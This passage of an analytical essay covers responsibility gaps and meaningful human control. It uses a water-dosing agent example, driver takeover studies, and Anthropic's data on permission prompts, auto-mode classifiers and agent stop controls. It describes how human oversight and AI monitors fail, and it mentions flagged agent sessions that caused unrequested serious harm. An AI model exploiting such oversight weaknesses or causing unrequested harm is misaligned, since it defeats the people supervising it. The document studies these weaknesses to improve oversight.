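Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with the first gap. The other gaps are often easier to close. The utility can keep logs and investigate an overdose, and its managers can explain to residents why they chose the agent, even if nobody can fully explain what the agent did. Training can make staff aware of their duties before anything goes wrong.

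Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. Douglas and colleagues cite one such paper, Tigard's *There is no techno-responsibility gap* (2021), to support their view that developers can be accountable for what their systems do. Kiener argues that AI instead creates an abundance of responsibility. The rinse overdose seems to fit, since the utility and the integrator could each have prevented it. But having many candidates doesn't help much if each did only a little wrong, or if each can blame the others.

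Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the debate corresponds to older disputes in the theory of responsibility. This may explain why better technical information doesn't settle it. Two people can agree on what the agent did and what the managers knew, and still disagree about whether foreseeing a risk is enough to make someone deserve blame for the harm.

A responsibility gap may also be acceptable. Nobody seems to need a culprit for the vehicle lost on Mars, and society can share the cost of some accidents through taxes and insurance. The law can also require compensation without fault, which is called strict liability. A gap is much harder to justify when the people harmed had no part in accepting the risk.

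### Risks that other people bear

Residents who drink the utility's water have almost no say in how the agent doses it. Douglas and colleagues start from this kind of inequality. They define an *ethical risk* of an AI system as the possibility that someone connected to it will fail to meet an ethical responsibility to someone else. People who make decisions about a risk are responsible to those who depend on those decisions.

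For each risk, analysts ask who decides, who benefits and who is exposed to harm. Douglas and colleagues describe four relationships in which one party depends on another, and each could arise at the waterworks.

| Relationship | Example |
|---|---|
| Paternalist: one party decides, and another both benefits and bears the risk | The utility chooses the agent, and residents get cheaper water but may drink an overdose |
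| Guarantor: one party decides and bears the risk, and another benefits | The integrator promises to pay for any damage the agent causes to the utility's equipment |
| Negative externality: one party decides and benefits, and another bears the risk | The utility saves on staff, and a fish farm downstream may receive overdosed water when the utility flushes the mains |
| Adjudicatory: a different party has each role | The regulator permits the agent, the utility saves money, and the fish farm bears the risk |

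Dependence can become *domination*, a term from political philosophy for arbitrary power over other people. Power is arbitrary if no effective, publicly known rules constrain how its holder uses it. Douglas and colleagues give the example of driverless taxis. The passengers have chosen to ride, and the developer is accountable to them, but pedestrians and other drivers have made no such choice and can do little except campaign for a ban. Traffic laws limit the developer, but within those laws it decides how much risk to impose on pedestrians and other drivers.

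The developer therefore has a duty to reduce the risk and must answer for how it manages that risk. If an autonomous taxi hits a pedestrian, the developer owes an explanation whether or not it is to blame. To blame the developer, investigators would also have to show that it could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances and had an effective way to reduce the risk.

This account suggests that the utility has duties because it can change the agent's permissions, and that these duties are especially important because residents can't. An assessment should therefore consider whether residents can refuse the risk as well as whether the operator can stop the pump.

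But the account depends on people fulfilling their duties. Douglas and colleagues say ethical responsibilities can prevent dependence from becoming domination, but accept that a decision-maker who neglects an obligation dominates the people who depend on it. A duty that nobody can enforce therefore gives residents little protection. They would be better protected if the utility had to publish its overdose figures and a regulator could order it to withdraw the agent.

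### Meaningful human control

Another approach is to design systems so that a gap is less likely to arise. The idea of *meaningful human control* began in the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for it.

- **Tracking:** the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.
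- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace the outcome of the system's operations back to at least one person involved in its design or operation.

On this account, people can keep meaningful control without directing each action. The north plant's agent could satisfy the tracking condition by raising the dose when germs increased and lowering it when the water was already safe. The agent that mistook the sensor's rinse for a shortage of chlorine failed this condition, because its response to the false reading defeated the utility's purpose in using it, which was to keep the water safe.

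Tracing requires more than naming a responsible person in a document. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes this person as someone who has the knowledge and ability to act, appreciates what the system can and cannot do, and understands that others may hold them morally responsible for it. If the utility named the night operator as responsible but gave her no way to detect a bad reading, it would be choosing someone to blame without satisfying this condition.

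The two conditions partly address Matthias's argument. A utility that satisfies them has someone who understands the system and can influence it, so his third premise is less likely to be true. But the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a system that meets both could still cause a harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) focus instead on *control gaps* and propose four ways to close them: making artificial agents capable of moral agency, providing meaningful human control, safety engineering and social control. At the waterworks, a hardware limiter does a great deal to address worries about control because it can prevent an overdose, but it does little to settle who is to blame if one occurs. Residents would presumably care more about having safe water than about knowing whom to blame, so control gaps seem the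 more urgent problem there. For Sparrow's weapon, however, someone would still need to answer for the remaining unlawful killings even if most were prevented.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, calling the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposing to replace it with two concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". A distinction like this would help an investigator, who needs to know whether nobody can work out who was responsible or whether the wrong people had control.

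### Turning meaningful human control into requirements

An engineer can't test a pump controller against a phrase like "relevant moral reasons". Calvert tries to make the concept usable in any field, drawing on work in defence, automated driving and healthcare, and on related ideas such as certification and contestable AI.

The result is a set of nine principles. Two of them are tracking and tracing. The others tell analysts to:

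- distinguish people close to the system's operation from those further away, such as designers and regulators
- examine the whole system, including its connections to other systems
- apply the concept both to new designs and to systems already in use
- keep improving the system and people's ability to control it
- involve a broad range of stakeholders
- make clear how people and machines share control
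- provide redundancy in case something fails

Calvert then turns the principles into a five-part process. When applied to the waterworks, some parts produce questions an inspector could answer, but each also requires some judgment.

| Part | What an inspector could check | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the sub-systems | Whether the map includes the sensor, agent, operator, integrator and regulator | How far from the plant the map should extend |
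| Examine control close to the system | Whether the operator can change the dose, and what training she has had | How much skill is enough |
| Examine control from further away | Whether the integrator can correct the agent after an incident | How quickly it should have to do so |
| Apply the tracing condition | Whether a trained person with authority is on duty, with a backup | Whether she understands the agent well enough to answer for it |
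| Apply the tracking condition | Whether the dose responds correctly in a set of test cases | Whose reasons the agent should follow |

Other researchers have produced more specific rules. Calvert describes Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach to weapons, which uses "if-then" statements. The "if" part specifies the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will do its task, and the "then" part specifies the human control required. A similar rule for the waterworks might be that if the agent requests a dose increase of more than 10% in an hour, then an operator must compare the reading with a second sensor before approving it. An inspector can check whether the software enforces this rule, but someone still has to justify the 10% threshold.

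Calvert illustrates the process with medical AI, where a physician might have to approve each diagnosis and the system might issue an alert when its confidence is low. The example shows how someone could apply the framework but doesn't test whether it improves control. Calvert also leaves the required level of redundancy to the designers of each system and says analysts must add the details for their own field.

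Tracking is the hardest condition to turn into a requirement. Calvert places the technical design needed to achieve it outside the paper's scope and says analysts must define and validate the relevant human reasons for each system. At the waterworks, the managers may want to save chlorine, while residents want safe water that doesn't taste of it. Engineers can test how the agent's dose changes with river water quality, but the utility and its regulator still have to decide how much unpleasant taste residents should accept for a slightly lower risk of disease.

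## Experiments on whether people can use the control they are given

Methods for rating an autonomous system assume that a person assigned to intervene can usually do so. Smith's fault trees include an operator who errs one time in 1,000, and ISO 26262 lowers the risk rating of faults that most drivers could handle. Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula takes 24 points off the dosing agent's risk score if an operator approves every dose. Judgments of blame depend on the same assumption, since blame requires control.

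Researchers have tested the assumption on plant operators, pilots and drivers, and more recently on people who supervise AI agents.

### The hardest tasks with the least practice

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why automation can make operators' jobs harder. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who have to watch the system and take over when it fails. This is harder than the routine work they used to do, and they now get less practice.

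An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched the process for years may have become inexperienced again. Such an operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Researchers now call this knowledge *situation awareness*. An operator who has to respond to an alarm within two minutes has no time to build it.

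Most people also can't keep watch for rare faults. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can detect the faults, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People also check a system less because it has worked well so far, a tendency called *automation complacency*.

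The automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the waterworks' chlorine supply gradually weakens. The agent runs the pump faster to keep the chlorine level steady, so the reading on the operator's screen stays normal until the pump reaches its maximum speed. By the time she has to take over, the supply has been weakening for hours.

Bainbridge's most basic objection to supervision is that a plant installs an automatic controller because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't follow them all as they happen, so can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

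Some remedies are simple. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. If shutting down is cheap and easy, the plant should do it automatically. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says nobody should build the plant. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to intervene. A utility that bought a dosing agent to save on staff might therefore have to spend some of the savings on drills.

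Bainbridge's paper is an argument about industrial plants and aircraft, not an experiment, but studies of automated driving have since tested several of its claims.

### How long drivers take to respond

According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, some supervising drivers lose track of the road because they turn to their phones or the car's entertainment system, while others let their minds wander because the task is monotonous. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on mental workload as mixed, with some studies showing too little or too much and others showing about the same as in manual driving.

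Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the warning, or from the critical event if there was no warning, to when the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

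Much of this range reflects how much time drivers were given to take over. In the slowest condition, they had a 60-second countdown and used part of it before taking over. Drivers with more time may check their mirrors or adjust their seats first, so a long takeover time doesn't necessarily mean they couldn't have reacted faster.

Zhang and colleagues built a statistical model to separate the influences. Its baseline is an urgent takeover at SAE Level 3 or above, with an audible warning, no other traffic to consider and a driver who is looking away from the road. Each other row changes one condition.

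| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 seconds |
| The driver is already supervising (Level 2) | 1.62 seconds |
| The driver must consider other road users | 2.58 seconds |
| There is no audible warning | 2.66 seconds |
| The driver is holding a device | 2.71 seconds |
| The situation is not urgent | 3.43 seconds |

The model uses logarithms, so the effects multiply. Holding a device increases the time by a factor of about 1.26, and other road users increase it by a factor of about 1.20. For a driver who faces both:

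2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.25 seconds

At 120 km/h, the car would travel about 108 metres in that time.

These averages probably make takeovers look safer than they are, because they leave out drivers who never reacted. If 99 drivers respond in 2.7 seconds and one sleeps through the warning and crashes, the reported mean is still 2.7 seconds. Practice probably lowers the averages too, since drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over, and most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions.

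Some studies found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload reacted fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. Earlier reviewers had suggested that less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver and that ten seconds seemed adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe figure, because crashes depend on the slowest responses rather than the average. They would prefer engineers to give drivers more time, for instance with longer-range sensors.

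Many of these studies gave drivers a warning, but a system can also fail without one. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied silent steering failures in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. Drivers' response times and corrections depended on how severe the failure was and how much else the drivers had to think about. Their model predicts many unsafe outcomes in plausible situations. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers began to respond to hazards significantly later when driving hands-off than when driving manually, which left them less time before a collision.

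### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

A driver who is looking at the road can still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo employees on a track, each in the driver's seat of a car that steered itself and followed another vehicle, mostly at 70 km/h. After 30 minutes in which no obstacle threatened a collision, the vehicle in front swerved to reveal either a full garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a stationary car. The driver then had about three seconds to avoid the object, which had also been briefly visible about 14 seconds before the car reached it.

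| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions and reminders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief instructions to supervise | Six steered away; the car braked automatically for everyone |
| 2 | 16 | A two-page manual and reminders to watch the road | Five crashed |
| 3 | 60 | Classroom training and reminders to watch the road; half also had reminders to hold the wheel | 16 crashed |

Drivers disengaged quickly in the first experiment. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Reminders largely fixed this in the second experiment, where nobody looked away for more than eight seconds.

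But 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) in the second and third experiments still crashed after looking at the obstacle. The training for the third experiment had explicitly covered the car's inability to detect objects on the road. Holding the wheel didn't help either. Nine of the 30 drivers with reminders to hold it crashed, seven of them with their hands on it, compared with seven of the 30 who only had reminders to watch the road. That difference is too small to show that holding the wheel made crashes more likely.

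Most of those who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Some had expected the car to brake or steer by itself. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed in the last two experiments rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. They gave these ratings after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their answers, but the interviews are consistent with the ratings. Half an hour of good driving by the car seems to have influenced some drivers more than what they had learned in the classroom.

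Attention still mattered in the third experiment. Six of the 16 drivers who crashed looked away from the road at some point in the five seconds before the obstacle, compared with three of the 44 who didn't crash. "Eyes on the road" therefore slightly overstates how attentive the drivers who crashed were, although they had all looked towards the obstacle when it was visible.

These drivers had the authority to intervene, a clear view, a working steering wheel and ordinary driving skills. They had little time, but most managed to act within it. Some lacked the belief that it was their job to act at that moment. An assessment that checks only for a stop button, a display and a trained operator would miss this problem, since an operator may see the chlorine rising and wait for the agent to correct it.

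### More automation and worse recovery

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments from fields such as process control and aviation. They divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system has a higher *degree of automation* if it takes on later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means performance improved with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

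| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally meant better routine work, somewhat less effort and worse recovery from a failure. The effect on awareness was less consistent: five of the 11 studies found a loss, four found no effect, and two found an improvement.

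Recovery seemed to suffer most when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Among the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the correlation with recovery was −0.90. This figure is weak evidence because it appears to rest on only two of the six. Still, a plausible explanation is that people who choose the action themselves have to keep thinking about the process.

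If so, an agent that only recommends a dose may already weaken the operator's ability to manage without it. The utility could instead have the agent show her the trend in the river water and its likely cause, and let her work out the dose. She would get more practice, but routine dosing might be less accurate, and a small error in the other direction can let germs reach the taps. The experiments don't identify a degree of automation that avoids this trade-off.

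Jamieson and Skraaning are sceptical about applying such results to real workplaces. They doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in essentially unpredictable ways. Some caution is justified, since the participants in most of the 18 experiments were students. The general pattern is still a good reason not to assume that an operator watching a very reliable agent will recover well when it fails.

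### People checking an AI agent's work

AI agents add a different difficulty, because a faulty result can look finished and correct. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic check and a comment revealed the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the check but contained a *silent defect*, such as an error in an unusual case. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions.

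Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

The success rate varied a great deal.

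| Group or situation | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|
| First round | 28% |
| Second round, after seeing the results of the first | 51% |
| Beginners in Python | 17% |
| Intermediate programmers | 39% |
| Advanced programmers | 57% |
| Task immediately after a visible failure | 50% |
| Task after a visible failure and then a correct result | 9% |

Programming skill was associated with better results, but experience with AI agents was not. This makes sense if checking code depends more on understanding the code than on knowing how to use the agent. But the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages for those two groups are rough.

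The last two rows suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but that one correct result is enough to reassure them. The evidence for this is weak, since the 9% is a single success in 11 tasks by six people. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure. The improvement in the second round is more encouraging, but without a comparison group it is hard to know whether feedback or practice produced it.

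Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Finding and repairing a defect takes time, so this difference doesn't show that reviewers should spend longer on each task. The successful participants paused their typing more, perhaps to read and think. Heart measurements didn't distinguish success from failure, and eye movements didn't do so reliably. A supervisor who looks busy or feels confident may therefore still be missing important errors.

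### Approval prompts, explanations and time pressure

Participants in the coding experiment reviewed six pieces of work, but a user of a real agent may face a stream of requests and develop what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls "approval fatigue". The paper also describes two biases that can affect a user's response to even a single request. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they agree with a decision more readily if they see it before forming their own view.

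To counter the second bias, the dosing screen could have the operator enter her own dose before seeing the agent's, at least for a random sample of requests. Dissanayake and colleagues cite earlier work on similar designs, which push people to think before or while they receive AI help. But the extra work can defeat the purpose. Bainbridge describes a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

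Explanations could help if they let a reviewer find the mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) focuses on this step, which it calls locating and defining errors. The coding experiment doesn't settle whether explanations help. Participants could ask the agent to explain its code, but the researchers didn't compare them with a group that couldn't. An explanation from the agent is also weaker evidence than a reading from a second chlorine sensor, because it may repeat the agent's mistake.

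Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about time pressure and other reasons for skipping checks. Some said they accepted lower-quality output when they were in a hurry, and one said that when busy she might not notice she was doing so. Others checked carefully at first and stopped once the system seemed to be doing well. These accounts rely on memory, but they fit the driving results, where drivers came to trust a car that had performed well for half an hour.

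### What simulators and short tasks can't show

Nearly all the takeover studies used simulators, where a crash can't injure anyone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers may respond less urgently there than on a real road, so the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the exact times. Victor and colleagues used a real car, but with test leaders on board and no other traffic. Some participants said hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had chosen not to intervene.

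Other features of the experiments probably make people perform better than they would at work. Participants know that researchers are watching them. They also meet failures far more often than they would in ordinary use. Four of the six coding tasks contained a defect, and every driver on the test track met an obstacle within about half an hour. An operator at the waterworks might go years without seeing an overdose, and a short experiment can't show how much her attention and manual skills would decline in that time.

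Professionals also have resources that participants lack, such as colleagues to consult and years of experience with one plant. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on AI oversight for being either purely conceptual or heavily reliant on artificial verification tasks. Reviewing finished code is only one part of supervising an agent in real work, where people also decide which tasks to give it and what it may do without asking.

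The experiments may therefore overestimate or underestimate how well people perform at work. But they show that skilled, instructed people can fail often enough that an assessor has reason to ask for evidence before assuming that human intervention will reduce the risk.

### Consequences for a controllability score

The second test-track experiment can be compared directly with an ISO 26262 rating. In BMW's lane-keeping example, analysts might rate a gentle drift out of the lane C1, because an attentive driver would probably steer back. Halfway through the experiment, Victor and colleagues made the car drift slowly into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers didn't intervene, even though the car took 8 to 18 seconds to return to its lane by itself.

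The result shows that a C1 rating based on a driver who is steering, or has just started supervising, shouldn't be applied to a driver who has sat with hands off the wheel for 15 minutes while the car drove well. The car maker would have to run tests with drivers in that condition or rate the drift as harder to control. A test of sixteen drivers on an empty track can't establish the correct class for a production car.

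The same correction applies to c, the probability that someone averts the harm. It helps to divide it into three parts:

c = P(notices) × P(realises she must act, given that she notices) × P(acts correctly in time, given both)

If an operator has a 95% chance of noticing an overdose, an 80% chance of realising that the agent won't correct it and a 90% chance of stopping the pump in time, c is about 0.68. These figures are invented, but they show that c can be mediocre even when each chance is fairly good. Reminders to watch the screen improve only the chance of noticing the overdose.

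Suppose again that an overdose begins on one night in 1,000 and will reach homes unless the operator stops it. The results change considerably with the source of c.

| Basis for c | c | How often harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's assumed operator | 0.999 | One night in 1,000,000 |
| The assumption that she catches nine in ten | 0.90 | One night in 10,000 |
| Drivers avoiding the obstacle on the test track | 0.72 | One night in about 3,600 |
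| Programmers fixing silent defects | 0.39 | One night in about 1,650 |
| No operator | 0 | One night in 1,000 |

The third and fourth rows come from drivers and programmers, not water operators, so they are not estimates for the plant. An assessor should try these values before relying on a more favorable one. The test-track figure is also uncertain, since 21 crashes among 76 drivers give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 39% for the crash rate, or roughly 0.61 to 0.81 for c.

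The utility could measure its own value of c with unannounced drills that show a simulated fault on the operator's screen during a quiet night, while the real plant stays safe. If c were only 0.9, the chance of passing 29 independent drills in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%, so 29 straight passes would be reasonable evidence that c is at least 0.9. Supporting Smith's figure of 0.999 by the same test would require nearly 3,000 straight passes. Frequent drills would also make operators expect a fault, so the results might overstate c.

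No utility is likely to run 3,000 drills, and few could justify giving a person such a high score. A hardware limiter on the pump would be easier to test and wouldn't depend on the operator's attention.

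## How much control people exercise over deployed systems

A drill at the waterworks would measure how many faults an operator catches, while records of ordinary use show how closely people supervise a system outside an experiment. The most detailed public figures for AI agents come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Driverless taxi companies have also released some information about the staff who help their cars remotely.

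### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. The API data covers thousands of customers, but the researchers couldn't reliably link *tool calls* (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) into sessions, so they could only examine each call separately.

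Claude Code users can approve actions one at a time or switch on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

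The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in 1,000 lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026. This increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models explain only part of it. After January, the figure fell somewhat.

For the API, the researchers had Claude classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls.

| What Claude found | Share of tool calls |
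|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval | 80% |
| A person involved in some way | 73% |
| A person involved, in the simplest tasks (such as editing a line of code) | 87% |
| A person involved, in highly complex tasks (such as writing a compiler) | 67% |
| An irreversible action, such as emailing a customer | 0.8% |

The figures for human involvement are upper bounds. Anthropic checked the classifications and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported a person where there was none. For example, a program that screens customers' messages handles text written by people, even if nobody supervises it. However, a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, not real work.

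The 0.8% share of irreversible calls is small, but it represents about 8,000 calls in the sample. Counting calls also makes irreversible actions look rare in long tasks. If an agent edits a file 199 times and then emails a customer in every run, only 0.5% of its calls are irreversible, but every run includes one. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can test the work before releasing it. The figures may not apply to an agent that runs a pump, or to agents built on other companies' models.

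### More monitoring or less attention

Anthropic interprets the Claude Code figures as evidence that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. A more worrying interpretation is that people check less because the agent has usually been right, as some drivers did on the test track.

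The rise in interruptions supports the first reading, since people who had stopped looking would have little reason to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, also supports it. In an average session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from a novice set off about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Experts also achieved verified success more than twice as often, and they were much less likely to give up when a session ran into trouble. The people who delegate the most therefore seem best placed to judge the results. But Claude rated their expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether they corrected it, so the ratings aren't independent of how the sessions went.

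Users' reasons for interrupting weaken the case that they are watching for danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A user can interrupt for any of these reasons without considering whether a command is dangerous. Anthropic also accepts that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The users who switch on auto-approval may not be the ones who keep watching, since the increases in auto-approval and interruption are both averages.

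Human involvement was lower in complex tasks, where mistakes may be harder to spot. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence that anyone would have caught a bad step.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Stopping to ask helps when the software can detect that it lacks information. The dosing agent that misread a sensor's rinse as a shortage of chlorine would have had no reason to ask.

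Each reading is probably true of some users. The figures are fairly good evidence that people change how they supervise as they gain experience, but much weaker evidence that their new approach catches serious errors.

### What people do with permission prompts

Approving each action may not catch many serious errors either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure had reached 97% by August 2026.

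A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were dangerous, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, though they may have rejected some just because they preferred another approach.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking before running shell commands, which can change or delete files.

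Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these two rates come from different people, but the decline is what one would expect if approving requests becomes a habit.

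The company then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode caught 89.0% of the commands. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised this to only 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but would have caught about 16 if people and the classifier had failed independently. A human reviewer may therefore add less as a second safeguard than one would expect from her success rate.

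Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default on most individual and team plans, so they need independent confirmation. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful than an engineer with a live database. But even if engineers refused dangerous commands three times as often in their own work, they would still approve more than half of them. Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula lowers an agent's risk score just because a person must approve its actions, and these results are a strong reason not to do that.

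Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

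### The controls that other agents offer

Anthropic's data can't show how much control people have over other companies' agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It draws on public documents and correspondence with developers, and grades the agents on Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels.

| Type of agent | Number | Typical autonomy level | How users can step in |
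|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | 12 | 1 to 3 | Many wait for the next message after each set of actions |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | Users have few opportunities until the task ends |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 in use | An event such as a new email can start the agent with nobody involved |

The documentation for 20 of the 30 agents describes a way to pause or stop them. Four agents can act autonomously but have no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, operators can only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. They may hesitate to do either, because stopping one faulty agent would also stop those working properly.

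Users also need to know what an agent is doing. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many business agents, the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone could monitor an individual task.

People who encounter these agents often have even less information. Twenty-one agents had no documented default of telling people that they were dealing with AI. Six agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, which makes it harder for a website's owner to block them or complain to the right company. Only seven agents publish stable technical identifiers that a website can check.

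Responsibility for safeguards is often split between companies. HubSpot provides the platform for its Breeze agents, which use OpenAI's models. The business that buys an agent configures it but can't inspect how the model works, and HubSpot can't anticipate every use. Staufer and colleagues tried to fill in 240 safety entries, such as test results and protective measures, and found no public information for 135 of them.

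Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and only four developers sent substantive comments, so an agent without a documented stop control may still have one. But a user can't rely on a control she doesn't know about, especially if she has only minutes to find it.

### Remote help for driverless taxis

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff answer requests from a driverless taxi's software, which can use or reject their advice. They don't continuously monitor the cars. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that staff can indicate that a lane is closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path.

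Waymo had about 70 of these staff on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week. This puts a limit on how much help they could have given:

70 people × 168 hours = 11,760 hours of work a week

4,000,000 miles ÷ 11,760 hours ≈ 340 miles per hour of work

Even if the staff were busy every minute, they could provide only one minute of help for every 5.7 miles driven. The real amount may be far smaller, but outsiders can't check. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. One of them, May Mobility, argued that such figures aren't comparable between companies and could be misleading, in a letter released by the senator's office (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). That concern is a reason to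 publish clear definitions with the figures rather than withhold them.

An average would also hide sudden surges in requests. If a power cut put out a city's traffic lights and 300 cars needed help at once, 70 people could answer fewer than a quarter of them immediately. The February staffing figure is already dated, since Waymo added 771 vehicles in Texas alone over about six months (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026*, 2026).

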